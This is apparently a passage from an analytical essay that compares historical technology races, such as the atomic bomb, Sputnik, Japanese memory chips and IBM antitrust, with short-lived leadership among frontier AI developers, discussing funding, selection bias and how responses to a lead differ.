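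Whether competitors kept racing depended largely on how they were funded. The Soviet Union, the United States and the public genome laboratories could draw on taxes or charity, and all of them sped up. Companies that had to justify the cost to shareholders, such as RCA and Intel, often left. The race models predict this pattern, since a competitor stays in longer when the prize is large compared with the cost of each attempt. The pattern also fits AI, where Google and Meta kept spending out of profits from other businesses while Inflection largely dropped out.

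In several cases, people used the lead to argue for plans they already had. Elliott wanted an education law before Sputnik, and Air Force generals wanted more missiles regardless of how many the Soviet Union had. Governments also acted on mistaken estimates of the lead. The CIA expected the American atomic monopoly to last several years longer than it did, and the supposed Soviet lead in missiles was actually an American one.

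Other features appeared in only one or two cases. The United States was the only leader that offered to hand control of its technology to an international body, and it attached conditions that its rival would not accept. Danger to human life drove the response in the atomic and missile cases but not in the commercial ones. Antitrust action came only against American companies that had dominated a market for years. A strong response also did not predict who would catch up. The Soviet Union built its own atomic bomb, but France's Plan Calcul failed, and South Korea overtook Japan in memory chips even though the United States had objected most to Japan's lead.

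### The races nobody remembers

These six cases are famous partly because someone reacted, so they make reactions to a visible lead look more common than they are. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 100 visible technological leads provoked a strong response. Historians remember 12 of those 20, because crises leave speeches, laws and court records, but only 4 of the other 80. Strong responses then make up three-quarters of the remembered cases, although the true rate is one in five.

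Several countries have visibly led in a technology without causing much alarm abroad. France put millions of homes online in the 1980s with Minitel, a terminal connected to the telephone network, and no foreign government treated it as a crisis. Japan led in industrial robots that same decade, but they caused much less trouble than its memory chips, which set off a trade dispute. Soviet crews lived on space stations for months at a time in the late 1970s, when the United States had no station in use. Reagan approved an American station only in 1984, and nothing like the 1957 alarm over Sputnik preceded his decision.

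A dominant company can attract help from its customers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In 2012, three of its largest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, bought shares in it and helped pay for its research. Its competitors Nikon and Canon did not follow it into the newest technology. Governments have restricted ASML's sales to China, but its customers never joined forces against it.

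Fame can also distort the cases that people do remember. People remember the story of national panic over Sputnik better than the poll results because the story is simpler. Surviving records create another bias. Zaidi and Dafoe concentrate on American decisions about the bomb because historians have written much less about Soviet ones. They also warn that early atomic history is in effect a single case, and that one shock could have changed the result. They therefore recommend learning more from how officials handled information and formed beliefs than from how events turned out.

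Comparing similar episodes that drew weak and strong responses helps show what besides a lead causes a reaction. Japan led in both robots and memory chips, but its chips caused more trouble because American companies were losing an existing business, the military depended on the product, and a well-organised trade association could file a complaint.

Accounts of AI have the same selection problem. In early 2024 Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's run of almost a year at the top of Epoch's index, and no model since has led for as long. The change caused far less alarm than DeepSeek's R1, which never led. A fair test would list every change of leader on a fixed measure, then record what competitors, governments and investors did after each one, including the many cases where they did nothing unusual.

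### How AI differs

The clearest difference is how quickly the lead changes. A model typically keeps first place on Epoch's index for about seven weeks, while IBM's antitrust case lasted thirteen years and the Microsoft suit took three and a half years to reach a settlement. At seven weeks each, about 26 models could take the lead even during a case as short as Microsoft's. Regulators could still act against a company's past conduct, but a remedy designed to restrain the leader might apply to a company that had fallen behind long before.

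A short lead also gives others less reason to respond strongly. IBM's competitors had to win over customers who had written their programs for IBM machines, and Netscape had to compete with Microsoft, whose operating system nearly everyone used. A business that uses Claude can switch to an OpenAI model much more easily, as the rapid movement of spending between the two companies in 2026 suggests. AI would become more like these earlier cases if customers came to depend on one developer's agents, stored data and tools. Leads in revenue and users already last longer than leads in test scores.

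The Cold War cases fit the contest between the United States and China better, because the American lead has persisted even as the leading company has changed many times. But Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months, while the Soviet Union needed four years to match the atomic bomb. Anyone can also download many of the models close to the frontier, whereas no government in 1945 could have obtained a working copy of its rival's bomb.

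Zaidi and Dafoe point to other differences between AI and nuclear technology. Private companies do most of the work in AI, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. Other countries can detect a nuclear test, but a training run is harder to verify. Once a country can retaliate after a surprise attack, more nuclear weapons add little strategic advantage, while AI has no obvious point at which a further lead stops being useful. The last difference could make leads in AI more alarming than their short duration suggests.

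Sputnik is the closest earlier case to AI in speed, and the American response outlasted the Soviet lead by decades. NASA opened on 1 October 1958, eight months after the United States matched the Soviet satellite with Explorer 1, and it still runs the American space programme.
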